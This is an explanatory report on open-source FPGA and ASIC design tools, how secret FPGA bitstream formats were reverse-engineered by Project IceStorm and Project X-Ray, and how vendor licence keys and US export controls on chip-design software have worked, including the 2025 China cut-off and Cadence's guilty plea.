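# Open-source chip design tools and reverse-engineered FPGA bitstream formats

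## What does vendor software do between a circuit description and a working chip?

Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to turn a written description of a circuit into a working chip. For decades, a few vendors supplied most of this software as closed, licensed programs. Open-source tools can now do much of the same work. Yosys and nextpnr are used for chips that the user configures, and OpenROAD and OpenLane for chips that a factory makes to order. Reverse-engineering projects such as Project IceStorm and Project X-Ray have also published descriptions of file formats that the chip makers keep secret.

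The tools serve two kinds of chip. The circuit in an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is fixed permanently during manufacture. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) leaves the factory as a grid of unconfigured logic elements and wires, and becomes a particular circuit when someone loads a file into it. According to LibreLane's *Glossary*, part of the manual for an open ASIC tool, an ASIC costs more up front than an FPGA but less per copy, takes up less area and runs faster. The Atlantic Council's *To secure reprogrammable chips, the US must address supply chain risks*, a think-tank study, values the FPGA market at roughly $10 billion, in a chip industry of nearly $700 billion, and lists F-35 fighters, Javelin missiles, Volvo's driver-assistance systems and Microsoft's Azure cloud among the uses of FPGAs.

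### From description to netlist

An engineer describes a circuit in a hardware description language (HDL) such as Verilog or VHDL. Project IceStorm, which documents Lattice Semiconductor's iCE40 family of small FPGAs, uses an example circuit small enough to trace down to individual bits. The circuit has two inputs, a and b, and one output, y. A single line, `assign y = a & b;`, defines its logic, so y is 1 only when a and b are both 1.

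Most useful circuits also need memory. One example is the 2-bit counter in YosysHQ's *Mapping to cell libraries*, a page of the Yosys manual, which has a clock, a reset and an enable signal. On each rising edge of the clock, the count returns to 0 if reset is high; otherwise it goes up by 1 if enable is high. The counter's dozen lines of Verilog describe this behaviour without specifying any gates, so software has to find a circuit that behaves that way.

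Synthesis produces a netlist, which is a list of logic elements and the connections between them. Yosys first rewrites the behaviour as large generic blocks such as adders and registers, then simplifies them, breaks them down into elementary gates, and finally replaces the gates with elements the target chip offers. The choice between FPGA and ASIC matters mainly in this last stage. In the counter, two flip-flops (one-bit memories that update on the clock edge) hold the count, and a little logic computes the next value. While the counter is counting, the low bit flips at every step and the high bit flips only when the low bit is 1.

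### The FPGA route

An FPGA of this kind builds logic from lookup tables (LUTs) rather than fixed gates such as AND. A LUT is a small memory that holds the truth table of one logic function. The input signals form an address, and the output is the bit stored there. A LUT in an iCE40 has four inputs and therefore 2⁴ = 16 stored bits, enough for any function of four signals.

In Project IceStorm's example the AND circuit ends up in one LUT near the left edge of the chip, with the contents 0001000000000000. Only the first four of those bits matter, because the chip drives the two unused inputs low. The FPGA consists of tiles, and each logic tile has its own block of configuration bits, 16 rows by 54 columns. Project IceStorm's *LOGIC Tile Documentation* gives the position of every truth-table entry in that block, counting from zero:

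| b | a | y (stored bit) | Position in the tile's block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | row 10, column 40 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | row 11, column 40 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | row 11, column 41 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | row 10, column 41 |

Setting the second and third entries to 1 as well turns the AND into an OR without changing the silicon.

Signals reach a LUT through routing switches, which are programmable connections between two wires and are also called PIPs in the literature. Each logic tile in an iCE40 has 32 local tracks, short wires that lead to the LUT inputs, and each track can take its signal from any of 16 sources. Five bits control each track. One turns on the track's driver and the other four select the source. In the AND circuit, b comes from the adjacent input/output tile, and the bit pattern 10101 connects it to a local track. The pattern 10111 would connect the same track to a longer horizontal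 wire instead, and the gate would compute with the wrong signal. The pin for a is three rows away, so its signal travels down a vertical wire, through a switch onto a horizontal one, and then through a local track into the LUT.

Place and route means choosing a position for every element of the netlist and a set of switches to connect them. The engineer usually fixes the pins (1, 10 and 11 in this example) and the software does the rest. A patient person could place and route one gate by hand, but the chips themselves are large. *Yosys+nextpnr* (Shah, Hung and colleagues, 2019) reports 125,000 wires and 1.3 million routing switches in a small iCE40 part, and 28 million switches in a larger Lattice FPGA with 85,000 logic elements.

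The choice of route also affects speed, sometimes greatly. Shah and colleagues connected one input pin to one output pin on an iCE40 with no logic in between, and measured a delay of at most 0.01 microseconds on the shortest route. When they modified the router to look for the longest route, the same connection used 45% of the reachable wiring and took about 25 microseconds. In an ordinary design, the slowest path, known as the critical path, limits the clock speed, so place-and-route software tries to keep it short.

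FPGAs also contain hard blocks, such as multipliers, memory blocks, clock generators and high-speed transceivers. These are fixed-function circuits for jobs that LUTs do badly, and they have their own configuration bits. Commercial designs normally use both LUTs and hard blocks. For example, *Stealing Maggie's Secrets* (2023), a study of the iCE40 inside Apple's iPhone 7, recovered a circuit with 3,241 LUTs, 1,342 flip-flops, 18 memory blocks and 4 arithmetic units.

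The last program in the chain packs the settings of all the tiles into one file, the bitstream. An iCE40 holds its configuration in SRAM, memory that loses its contents without power, so the FPGA reloads the bitstream from external storage at every start.

### Why nobody outside the vendor has the table

The bit positions above come from reverse engineering. Lattice did not publish them, and its competitors are no more forthcoming.

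FPGA makers document how to load a bitstream file. F4PGA's *Bitstream format*, from a project for open FPGA tools, describes the loading sequence for the 7-series chips of Xilinx (now part of AMD). The steps are to synchronise, check the device's identity, load the data, verify a checksum and start up. For details, the page refers readers to the manufacturer's guide, which does not explain what the data means. The loading sequence is not fully documented either, and the F4PGA page describes one register only with the remark "No idea what this does yet."

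The bitstream format is secret, although *Stealing Maggie's Secrets* points out that anyone with the vendor's tools can generate as many bitstreams as they like. Publishing the format would expose details of the FPGA maker's architecture and make it easier to copy its customers' designs. With a database of which bits control which feature, a program can automatically turn a bitstream back into a netlist. The researchers used this method to read the iPhone's circuit, which was not protected by encryption.

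Keeping the bitstream format secret leaves the vendor in charge of the final step. *Bitfiltrator* (2022), a paper on reverse-engineering newer Xilinx chips, explains that Xilinx lets users customise its toolchain at several points, but every flow has to end in the company's design suite, Vivado, because Vivado generates the bitstream.

### The ASIC route

For a chip that will be manufactured, the same AND gate becomes standard cells, which are small ready-made layouts of gates and flip-flops. The demonstration library in the Yosys manual has five cells: a buffer, a NOT, a NAND, a NOR and a flip-flop. It has no AND, so the natural substitute is a NAND followed by a NOT, which takes up 4 + 3 = 7 units of area, compared with 18 for a single flip-flop. A real library often comes with the foundry's process design kit (PDK), the set of files that describes what its process can make, including layers,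 rules and transistor models. An engineer cannot produce a layout for a process without its PDK.

IHP's *LibreLane*, a tutorial from a German research institute that runs its own chip production line, takes an 8-bit counter through the remaining steps. The engineer supplies the Verilog and a four-line configuration file, which sets a clock period of 10 nanoseconds (100 MHz), and starts the flow with one command. The software draws the outline of the design, places the cells inside it, adds a small tree of buffers to carry the clock to the eight flip-flops, and lays out the metal wires that connect everything. For an ASIC, routing creates these wires as new shapes on each metal layer, whereas FPGA routing selects from wires already on the chip.

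The layout must then pass sign-off, the final checks before manufacture. Silicon Sprint's *Module 4*, part of a chip-design course, separates the electrical checks from the geometric ones. The tools first estimate the resistance and capacitance of the wires as drawn, recompute the timing with those figures, and look for places where the supply voltage sags. Engineers can still repair the design at this point, before they commit to the geometric checks. A design rule check (DRC) tests the shapes against the foundry's manufacturing rules, and a layout-versus-schematic check (LVS) confirms that the shapes still form the intended circuit.

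The result is a GDSII file, which describes flat geometric shapes in a binary format that Calma Company developed in 1978. Foundries increasingly prefer OASIS, a more compact successor, and designers convert the file. Sending the file to the foundry is called tapeout because the data was once delivered on magnetic tape. The foundry uses the file to make masks, which print the circuit onto silicon. A mistake found after tapeout may require new masks and another manufacturing run, whereas a corrected bitstream can be loaded within minutes.

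### Who supplies the tools

The company that makes an FPGA also supplies the software for it. Shah and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the only access to the silicon was through closed tools "provided exclusively by the FPGA vendor", though their own paper described an early exception. Independent EDA companies also sell synthesis software for FPGAs, but the later steps depend on data about tiles, switches and bits that only the vendor had, so those steps stayed in the vendor's program (iCEcube2 for Lattice's iCE40, Vivado for recent Xilinx parts).

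ASIC designers buy their software from specialists instead. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts the combined market share of Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA at over 85%. These companies have no secret equivalent of the bitstream, because other people's software can also write GDSII files, the final output of the process. Outsiders are more likely to lack the foundry's material. No PDK was entirely open-source until SkyWater, an American foundry, released one for its 130-nanometre process with Google and the start-up Efabless.

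### Why anyone would want rules here

Interest in building rules into computing hardware has grown with concern about AI, and the best-known proposals deal with AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run large models. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposed an operating licence for these chips. A security module would stop the chip from operating without a licence key, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. A smuggled chip would stop working when its key expired.

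*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar licence that works offline, as well as ways for an owner to prove where a chip is, how many other chips it is connected to, and what sort of training it has carried out.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, went further with flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), a design that puts the accelerator and a secure processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. All data entering or leaving passes through the secure processor, which could cap the size of a training run or require a valid licence for large ones. Opening the enclosure would permanently disable the accelerator, for instance by blowing microscopic fuses. New rules would need signatures from a quorum of authorised parties, so that no single government could impose them.

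Much of this is still only proposed. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms for feasibility and placed on-chip metering and hardware-embedded enforcement among the least mature.

Even if the engineering succeeds, the controls would restrict only the chips that contain them. CNAS aims its mechanisms primarily at data-centre AI chips, and O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. They present this narrow scope as an advantage because rules could leave nearly everyone else alone. It also means an engineer who writes an accelerator in Verilog and loads it onto an FPGA, or sends it to a foundry, gets no licence module unless they choose to add one.

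How much this matters depends on the circuit. An FPGA is a poor substitute for a cluster of top-end accelerators. According to the Atlantic Council's study, most FPGAs on the market are made on 16- to 28-nanometre processes, while the leading edge in mid-2025 was 3 nanometres. But data centres do use FPGAs for AI work, and a rule about permitted circuits might cover any function that a government or a rights holder wanted to restrict, not just AI.

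Such a rule could be enforced in four places. The first is the design tool, which can require a licence key and whose vendor can cut off customers when export law requires it. The second is the bitstream format, because keeping it secret stops users from bypassing the tool if they have no other way to write the file. The third is the device, which could run a check of its own. *Securing Bitstreams*, documentation from the FPGA maker Efinix, describes files signed with a private key that the customer currently creates or specifies, but a regulator could hold that key instead. The fourth, for an ASIC, is the factory, which receives the complete layout before it makes anything.

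Vendor software once provided both the design tool and the file format. The question is whether it is still a useful place to put rules about circuits now that open tools and reverse-engineered formats exist, and if not, where those rules could go.

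## What rules has vendor design software enforced so far?

Vendors' design software enforces rules about who may run it by checking for a licence when it starts. The vendor decides who gets a licence, but for more than a decade the US government has required vendors to refuse particular Chinese customers, and for forty days in 2025 the restriction covered the whole of China. Licence agreements and export regulations also limit what people may design. To enforce those limits, vendors have to rely on what customers tell them and what their own staff happen to notice.

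### Keys, editions and locked blocks

A licence key is a small file that the vendor issues and the program reads. Under Xilinx's *DocNav End User License Agreement* (2026), a "node-locked" seat works only on the machines that the key allows. According to Torchia's *Vivado 2026.1 and Linux* (2026), a Vivado key contains the address of the computer's network card or the computer's name, so a copy of the file does not work on another machine. A "floating" seat lets a company install the software anywhere but caps how many people can use it at once. Trial keys expire, typically after 30, 60 or 90 days. A customer who replaces a computer has to request a new key, and may have to certify that the old one no longer exists.

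The agreement formally covers only a documentation viewer, but it licenses customers to develop, synthesise and test designs. The wording clearly comes from the agreements for the design tools.

AMD's *Designed Around Your Needs* describes five editions of Vivado, starting with release 2026.1 in June 2026. All five use the same installer, and the licence file unlocks the chips and features the customer has paid for.

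| Edition | Price (node-locked / floating) | Term | FPGAs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASIC | free (node-locked only) | one year, renewable | all 7-series, smaller UltraScale and UltraScale+ |
| CORE | $1,200 / $1,800 | one year | all 7-series, UltraScale and UltraScale+ |
| PRO | $2,400 / $3,000 | one year | the same, plus Versal |
| ENTERPRISE | $4,395 / $5,495 | perpetual | all |
| GOLD | $10,000 / $15,000 | perpetual | all |

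The 7-series is the oldest of these families and Versal is the newest. The free edition also limits simulation to 50,000 design instances and offers only basic debugging. An earlier version of AMD's price list listed encrypted bitstreams as a feature of four of the five editions, evidently the paid ones. When an annual licence runs out, AMD suspends use of the tool until the customer renews.

Vendors also supply ready-made circuit blocks, known as IP cores. Xilinx delivers some as readable Verilog or VHDL and others as encrypted netlists, which customers may build into a design but not alter. The more valuable cores need a separate paid licence. This requirement is the closest these licences come to controlling what a circuit contains, because the customer needs permission to use a specific block. But it covers only Xilinx's version of the block, so an engineer who writes a different circuit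 to do the same job does not need a licence key.

AMD also collects usage data. Under the Xilinx agreement, this can include the family, size and speed grade of the target chip and the features the customer used. One stated purpose is to check that customers comply with their licence. The agreement excludes design files, source code and netlists, so AMD can learn that someone is designing for a large Versal chip, but not what the design does. Collection is on by default, and AMD advertises the option to switch it off as a benefit of the GOLD edition.

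Every official flow for recent Xilinx chips ends in Vivado, so these locks also give AMD some control over hardware its customers have already bought. A customer without a working copy of Vivado can write and simulate Verilog with other software, but cannot put the result on the chip.

Ahead of the June release, AMD restricted the free edition of Vivado to Windows, so Linux users would have had to pay at least $1,200 a year. Tom's Hardware's *AMD leaves Linux FPGA users in the lurch* reported the angry reaction and AMD's defence that 70% of Vivado users were on Windows. AMD then reversed the decision, and its current page lists both Windows and Linux for BASIC, the free edition.

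One less noticed change survived, which is that the new free edition needs a new licence key every year, although the key is free. Slashdot's *AMD (Xilinx) is Excluding Linux From the Free Tier* quotes AMD's assurance that the previous free edition, version 2025.2, needs no licence and that people can go on using it forever. AMD can now refuse free users a key each year, but this affects only those who want the newer release.

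### Export controls on design software

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, keeps a blacklist called the Entity List. Sellers need a government licence to supply a listed organisation with any product under US export jurisdiction, including software. In 2019 this requirement effectively cut off HiSilicon, the chip-design arm of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, from American design tools.

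A blacklist restricts only the customers named on it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Cotton Ask Administration to Restrict Sale of Chip-Making Software to China*, a letter from two Republican lawmakers, complained that the Huawei ban had done nothing to stop other Chinese companies from buying licences. Their main example was Phytium, an ostensibly civilian chip designer. According to press reports they cited, Phytium had used American software to design chips for supercomputers at a Chinese military centre for hypersonic weapons research. BIS listed Phytium in April 2021, after the reports appeared.

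In August 2022 BIS restricted a type of software instead of a set of customers. ESD Alliance (2026), the trade body for design-software companies, summarises the control as applying to certain software "specially designed" for developing circuits with any gate-all-around transistor structure. In these transistors, the electrode that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side. According to Caixin's *Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads* (2025), Samsung adopted this structure for its 3-nanometre chips, and TSMC chose it for 2 nanometres.

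Richardson and Aarne report in *Holes In the Chip Design Software Export Controls* that Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens soon asked publicly whether the rule covered a program that was equally good for gate-all-around and older transistors. The same placer or router can serve both. Richardson and Aarne think the ambiguity let vendors remove the gate-all-around features and keep selling otherwise similar products to Chinese engineers.

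Later rules are broader. According to ESD Alliance's June 2026 summary, a seller needs a licence for any American chip-design software if it knows the customer will use the software to design an advanced chip for production in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Since December 2024 BIS has also controlled software for packaging several chips together, and it has confirmed that licence keys fall under the same controls as the software they unlock. The controls on keys matter because a customer may be unable to use a program downloaded years ago until the vendor sends a new key.

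### The forty-day cut-off in 2025

According to a company filing quoted in TipRanks' *Cadence Design says engaging with BIS for clarification on EDA export license*, BIS wrote to Cadence on 23 May 2025 that it now needed a licence to export design software and technology in two broad categories, 3D991 and 3E991, whenever any party to the deal was in China or was a Chinese military user anywhere. BIS's stated reason was an unacceptable risk of military use. Siemens received notice on the same day, according to a statement in Schnitger Corporation's *US government tells vendors to stop selling EDA in China* (2025). Synopsys (2025) received its letter on 29 May, just after announcing its quarterly results, and withdrew its financial forecasts for the quarter and the year. The Edge Singapore later reported that BIS also sent notices to smaller toolmakers.

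BIS did all this without publishing a rule. Kirkland & Ellis' briefing *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) identifies the documents as "is informed" letters, which bind only the companies that receive them. BIS had normally used such letters to warn a seller about specific buyers, but this time it treated all of China as the risk. The law firm linked the move to the trade dispute with China over rare earth minerals and said the administration might withdraw the letters if relations improved.

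The effects reached customers within days. A source at a Chinese chip-design company told Caixin that by 29 May nobody there could download Cadence's software or Siemens's Calibre, a widely used program for sign-off checks. Synopsys's software was still available that day, but Schnitger Corporation cited a Reuters report that Synopsys had stopped taking new orders in China.

Programs already installed in China kept working, Kirkland & Ellis explain, but the letters barred updates, patches and other services. TechNode (2025) expected the damage to reach each customer when its contract ran out, so a company whose licence expired that summer faced design delays, while one with two years left had time to look for alternatives.

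Few of them had to find out, because BIS withdrew the letters with immediate effect on 2 July. Synopsys announced that it was restoring access, as did Cadence in a filing quoted in TipRanks' *Cadence restoring access for affected customers as BIS rescinds license notice*. The Edge Singapore reported that Siemens had already restored access for all its Chinese customers. According to the same report, China provided about 16% of Synopsys's revenue and 12% of Cadence's.

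The episode showed that the US government can halt the supply of commercial design tools to a whole country in under a week by sending letters to a handful of companies. It was too short to show how much harm a long cut-off would do, since most customers still had working licences when it ended.

The Wire China concluded that the temporary ban had still benefited Chinese toolmakers. A possible reason, according to TechNode, is that design software improves when paying customers find bugs and demand fixes, so a rule that pushes Chinese chip companies towards local tools gives local developers the customer feedback they lack. Empyrean, the largest Chinese supplier, announced during the cut-off that it aimed to join the top tier of the industry. The shift towards local tools had begun before the letters were sent. By TechNode's figures, the three big vendors' share of design-tool sales in China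 fell from over 90% in 2019 to around 80% in 2025.

Synopsys has nevertheless kept investing in the Chinese market. In autumn 2026 it agreed with OpenAI to develop a specialised AI model for chip design. Its chief product management officer, Ravi Subramanian, then said the company was exploring similar tools for China with Chinese AI laboratories, according to IT之家's *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计* (2026), a Chinese news item based on a Nikkei Asia interview.

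### Cadence's customer in Changsha

Less than four weeks after the letters were withdrawn, Cadence agreed to plead guilty to violating the older controls, which applied customer by customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* contains the most detailed public account of how a vendor's checks can fail.

BIS added China's National University of Defense Technology to the Entity List in February 2015. The university answers to the country's Central Military Commission, and BIS linked it to supercomputers that the agency believed were used in work on nuclear explosives. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept supplying a customer called Central South CAD Center, an alias for the university, until September 2020. The customer's listed address, 54 Beiya Road, did not exist, but the university's campus had a 54 Deya Road.

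Between 2015 and 2020 the subsidiary made 56 illegal sales and loans to this customer, worth $45.3 million. Software sold on its own accounted for only $2.6 million of that. Most of the rest was hardware for testing chip designs, which Cadence's engineers had to install and maintain in person. Licensed circuit blocks made up another $10.8 million.

Cadence's staff had many chances to notice who the customer was. In May 2015 an employee warned colleagues by email to be careful which name they used for the customer, because the subject was "too sensitive". Technicians visited the campus, and one described it as a military site. A vice president wrote that the customer designed chips for Tianhe, then among the fastest supercomputers in the world. The finance department found almost no evidence that the company existed, but extended it credit because of its payment history. In January 2019 Cadence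 asked the customer for a letter confirming that no prohibited user or use was involved.

When Cadence's American lawyers halted the customer's account, the company transferred the customer's software and circuit blocks to Phytium, which employees had internally called "the same customer". Cadence stopped the hardware transfers before the US government added Phytium to the Entity List.

Licence keys enforced export controls better than Cadence's staff did. Between 2016 and 2021, Huawei, the Chinese chip foundry SMIC and the Russian chipmaker Mikron all downloaded Cadence software after BIS had listed them, because of gaps in Cadence's systems. Cadence had ended its dealings with them and did not send keys for most of what they downloaded, so most of it stayed locked. A key is effective once the vendor has correctly identified the customer and decided to refuse it. At the Changsha campus,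 the subsidiary supplied its customer despite having reason to know who it was.

Cadence's combined penalties and forfeitures total over $140.6 million, roughly three times the value of the illegal transactions (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc*, 2025). Cadence must also audit its export compliance twice and report the results to BIS by March 2027 and March 2028.

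### How restricted companies get the software anyway

None of the ways around these controls depends on open-source tools. The simplest is to buy licences before the controls take effect. Vendors usually license design software for a fixed term, and Richardson and Aarne found estimates of one year for Huawei's contracts and three years for the industry generally. They also reported a rumour that Huawei had signed a multi-year deal just before the October 2022 controls. The lawmakers' letter about Phytium cited reports that hundreds of companies run by Chinese regional governments had bought licences in bulk.

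Front companies are another route, which Richardson and Aarne consider the most important. A buyer can set one up in days, but the authorities may need years to close it down. The databases BIS staff use crash routinely, according to a think-tank report that Richardson and Aarne cite. Companies can also try to obtain the tools through a foreign partner. Richardson and Aarne describe how Huawei tried and failed to share licences through a joint project with the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics.

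Richardson and Aarne report that the chip company InnoGrit cracked Synopsys's licence keys. They still think piracy is difficult for advanced chips, because the software has to keep pace with the foundry. A foundry revises its process design kit about once a month, they estimate, and each revision checks the customer's software licence. A designer with a cracked copy falls behind the current kit, and the foundry is likely to notice when it receives the design. Their evidence comes mostly from Chinese writers on the industry. They conclude that individuals can pirate tools for chips down to about 28 nanometres, while an organisation with Huawei's resources might go further. The licence check also works only if the foundry cares whether its customers' software is legal.

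The last option is to use Chinese software. China has at least 60 design-tool companies, more than the rest of the world combined by TechNode's count, and together they make nearly every kind of tool. Quality is a problem, though, and the products that have passed customers' trials mostly serve analogue chips and older processes. Empyrean and its rival Primarius advertise support for 7 or even 5 nanometres, but their tools cover only part of the work. Richardson and Aarne credit Empyrean with a complete set of tools at 28 nanometres, thirteen years after Cadence offered one. According to an AI-generated summary attached to Caixin's article, Huawei and domestic partners developed a tool for 14 nanometres and above in 2023.

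It is hard to measure how much the controls have achieved despite all this. Huawei produced 7-nanometre chips in 2023, and Richardson and Aarne assume that American software was involved. They argue that the earlier bans on ZTE and Huawei, which analysts had called a success, probably hurt the companies mainly because they also cut off processors and access to TSMC's factories. When they wrote, every control on design software had come with a control on hardware. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, Reinsch and Junusova found a slow decline in the American share of the market, and judged labour shortages and poor enforcement to be bigger threats to US economic security than Chinese substitutes.

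One proposed remedy is for vendors to stop shipping the software and let customers use it only on the vendor's servers. Customers would then have no local copy to crack, and the vendor could spot shared accounts or heavy use from China. Richardson and Aarne accept that, without on-site audits, false identity papers and virtual private networks would still defeat this approach. Export law would also need attention, because the ESD Alliance's webinar advised companies that providing software as an online service is not inherently an export.

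### Controlling users and controlling designs

Some written rules restrict the purpose of a circuit. The Xilinx agreement forbids customers to pass the software to anyone whose end use involves nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, rockets or unmanned aircraft, and it prohibits work on supercomputers in China. The American rule on advanced chips also depends on what the customer intends to design. In each case the vendor learns the purpose by asking or by inferring it from what it sees. Vivado's usage reports would not reveal the purpose, because they leave out the design.

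Design software checks whether a circuit's timing works, whether its wires are too close together, and whether the customer has paid for a particular chip or block. Nothing in AMD's terms, the export rules or the Cadence case involves a program that examines a circuit to work out its purpose. A circuit that passes the existing checks might end up in a medical scanner or a missile. Purpose is also hard to infer from a netlist. An array of multipliers can process radar signals or run a neural network, and which one it does may depend on software loaded years later.

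Cadence's conduct in Changsha suggests that better information would not have been enough. In its account plan, the subsidiary promised the customer strong support on a 7-nanometre project, and a senior executive knew about the supercomputer. The company had a fair idea of what the customer was using its tools to build, and it had a commercial reason to continue.

The US government also checks chips at the factory. Its due-diligence rule for foundries treats certain advanced logic chips as restricted data-centre chips unless the manufacturer can rebut that presumption. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) made rebuttal harder. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the change applies to chips from designers without approved or authorised status, and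 depends on where the designer or its parent company is based. The burden falls on the companies that make and package the chip, whichever software its designers used.

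## How is a secret bitstream format worked out, and how much work is it?

If another program can write an FPGA's bitstream, a licence check in the vendor's software can't stop people from configuring the chip. To write a bitstream, a program needs a bit database, which lists the bits that control each feature of the chip. Researchers have reconstructed several of these databases by studying the bitstreams that vendors' software produces.

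### Comparing bitstreams

The basic experiment is to build two designs that differ in one feature and look for the bits that changed. For example, the first four LUT entries of Project IceStorm's AND gate are 0001. If a researcher rebuilds the circuit as an OR gate, the entries become 0111, and two bits in the tile change, at row 11, columns 40 and 41. (The file's checksum also changes, so the researcher has to learn to ignore it.) Those two bits must hold the second and third entries, but the comparison does not show which is which. A third build with the contents 0101 differs from the AND gate only in the second entry, and only the bit at column 40 changes, so that bit holds the second entry and the bit at column 41 holds the third.

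In the third build, a LUT containing 0101 passes on input a and ignores b, so synthesis software would normally disconnect b or remove the LUT altogether. The experiment works only if the researcher prevents this. F4PGA's *Project X-Ray Documentation* (2025), the manual of a project that documents Xilinx's 7-series chips, tells contributors to fix the position of each test element and mark it as not to be touched, because the test circuits are often very artificial.

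A simple comparison can also give misleading results for routing switches. In the 7-series, each destination wire has a block of up to about ten bits that selects its source, and each source sets two of them. One source for the wire SE2BEG3 uses bits 05_57 and 11_56, and another uses 08_56 and 11_56. A researcher who swaps one source for the other sees two bits change but misses 11_56, which is 1 in both files. Comparing either file with one from a design that leaves the wire unconnected reveals it. Some switches in Vivado's lists have no bits, because the connection is permanent or because Vivado produces the same effect by rearranging the contents of a LUT.

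### Repeated tiles

An FPGA repeats a few kinds of tile many times, so a researcher doesn't have to test most of its bits individually. The 1K size of the iCE40 has 160 logic tiles with 864 configuration bits each, or 138,240 bits in total. Since the logic tiles share one layout, a map of 864 bits covers them all. The researcher then has to find where in the file each tile's block begins.

Project X-Ray's database is divided in the same way. One set of files lists the bits of each tile type, counted from the start of the tile, and another file gives the starting address of every tile on a particular chip. Adding another chip in the same family therefore takes much less work than the first. Project X-Ray has 78 numbered fuzzers, the scripts that build test designs and extract the bits. According to the F4PGA manual, adding a chip to a family the project already covers requires running seven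 of them. The Artix-7 35T needs even less work because it has the same internal structure as the 50T.

### Project IceStorm

Claire Wolf and Mathias Lasser, who did the research for Project IceStorm, chose the iCE40 because it has a minimal, very regular architecture with few kinds of tile. Lattice also sold a cheap development board for it, the iCEstick, which made it easy for other people to try the results.

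According to Project IceStorm's *Bitstream File Format Documentation*, an iCE40 bitstream opens with some readable comments. The bytes 7E AA 99 7E (in hexadecimal) then mark the start of the actual data, which is a sequence of commands. The first digit of a command byte gives the operation, and the second gives the length of its argument. For example, 11 02 means operation 1, which selects a memory bank, with a one-byte argument of 2. Other commands set the bank's dimensions, test a 16-bit checksum, or wake the chip up at the end.

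Most of the file is data for eight memory banks. Four of them hold the configuration, one for each quarter of the chip, and the other four hold the contents of the memory blocks. The other tiles' blocks of configuration bits are 16 rows high, like those of the logic tiles, but narrower, with 42 columns for a memory tile and 18 for an input/output tile. Each bank's addresses start from its own corner of the chip, so they run upwards in one quarter and downwards in another. The input/output tiles along the top and bottom edges have their bits in a scrambled order. A routine in IceStorm's software handles all this by converting between a bit's position in its tile and its position in the bank. Of the bits that belong to no tile, some do nothing and others control hard blocks or resources that the whole chip shares.

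Wolf and Lasser documented the commands as Lattice's software uses them. They were unsure how the chip would respond to the same commands arranged differently, because a researcher who studies only the software's output sees only the arrangements it produces.

Project IceStorm made its first public release on 22 March 2015. On 13 April it added IcePack, which writes bitstream files, and on 27 May it announced a complete open flow, with Yosys for synthesis and Arachne-pnr for place and route. The working toolchain came 66 days after the first release, though the research had obviously begun earlier. Support for the 8K chips followed in July and timing analysis in January 2016.

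The researchers checked their work by converting bitstreams from Lattice's iCEcube2 back into Verilog. They say they are "pretty confident" that their record of the 1K and 8K chips is complete, because the recovered circuits seem correct for every bitstream that iCEcube2 generates for two of the parts. This test is demanding because one misread switch can break a circuit, but it would miss any feature that iCEcube2 never uses.

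### Project X-Ray

The 7-series is a much bigger job. The configuration data for the Artix-7 50T, the chip Project X-Ray concentrated on, is 547,420 words of 32 bits, or about 17.5 million bits. Changing one feature at a time would take far too long, so the fuzzers change many at once, and a program works out which bits control which feature.

A typical fuzzer targets one kind of element, such as a multiplier or an input/output pin. A script writes a Verilog design that contains many copies of the element with randomly chosen settings, and saves the settings in a separate file. Vivado turns the design into a bitstream, and the fuzzer repeats this with new random settings. A second script then lists, for every tile in every bitstream, which features were on and which bits were 1. Finally a program called segmatch, which Project X-Ray's *Tools* describes, looks for the bits that go with each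 feature. Here is an invented case with four builds and three bits:

| Build | Feature | Bit P | Bit Q | Bit R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | off | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | on | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | off | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only P is 1 whenever the feature is on and 0 whenever it is off, so P is the candidate. If a second feature were also on only in builds 1 and 3, nobody could tell from these four builds which feature P controls. More builds make such coincidences less likely.

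The number of builds needed grows slowly with the number of tiles. The F4PGA manual gives the example of 200 tiles, with one bit in each that the fuzzer sets at random. Testing the tiles one at a time would take 200 bitstreams, but the theoretical minimum is eight, because eight binary digits can form 256 different patterns. Random settings need a few more builds because two tiles can get the same pattern by chance. Two hundred tiles make 19,900 pairs, and after eight builds each pair has a 1 in 256 chance of matching, so about 78 pairs would be indistinguishable. After 20 builds the expected number drops to 0.02.

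The results go into plain text files with one line per feature. For the built-in resistor on an input/output pin, the database gives these patterns:

| Setting | Bit 38_92 | Bit 38_94 | Bit 39_93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pull the pin high | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pull the pin low | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the last value | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Pulling the pin low is encoded as three zeros, but an unconfigured element may look the same, which makes the bitstream harder to interpret.

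Routing caused the most trouble. Vivado chooses the route between two points automatically, so a fuzzer has to steer it toward a particular switch. Under the manual's procedure, users rerun the general routing fuzzer until it finds no new switches. Results were uneven in the manual's log of sample runs. In one run, 200 test designs produced 3,374 database lines, and a follow-up fuzzer cut the number of unsolved switches from 279 to 9. In another, the count stayed at 294 after the follow-up. The project wrote separate fuzzers for several awkward groups of switches, including one group that the general fuzzers had occasionally solved incorrectly.

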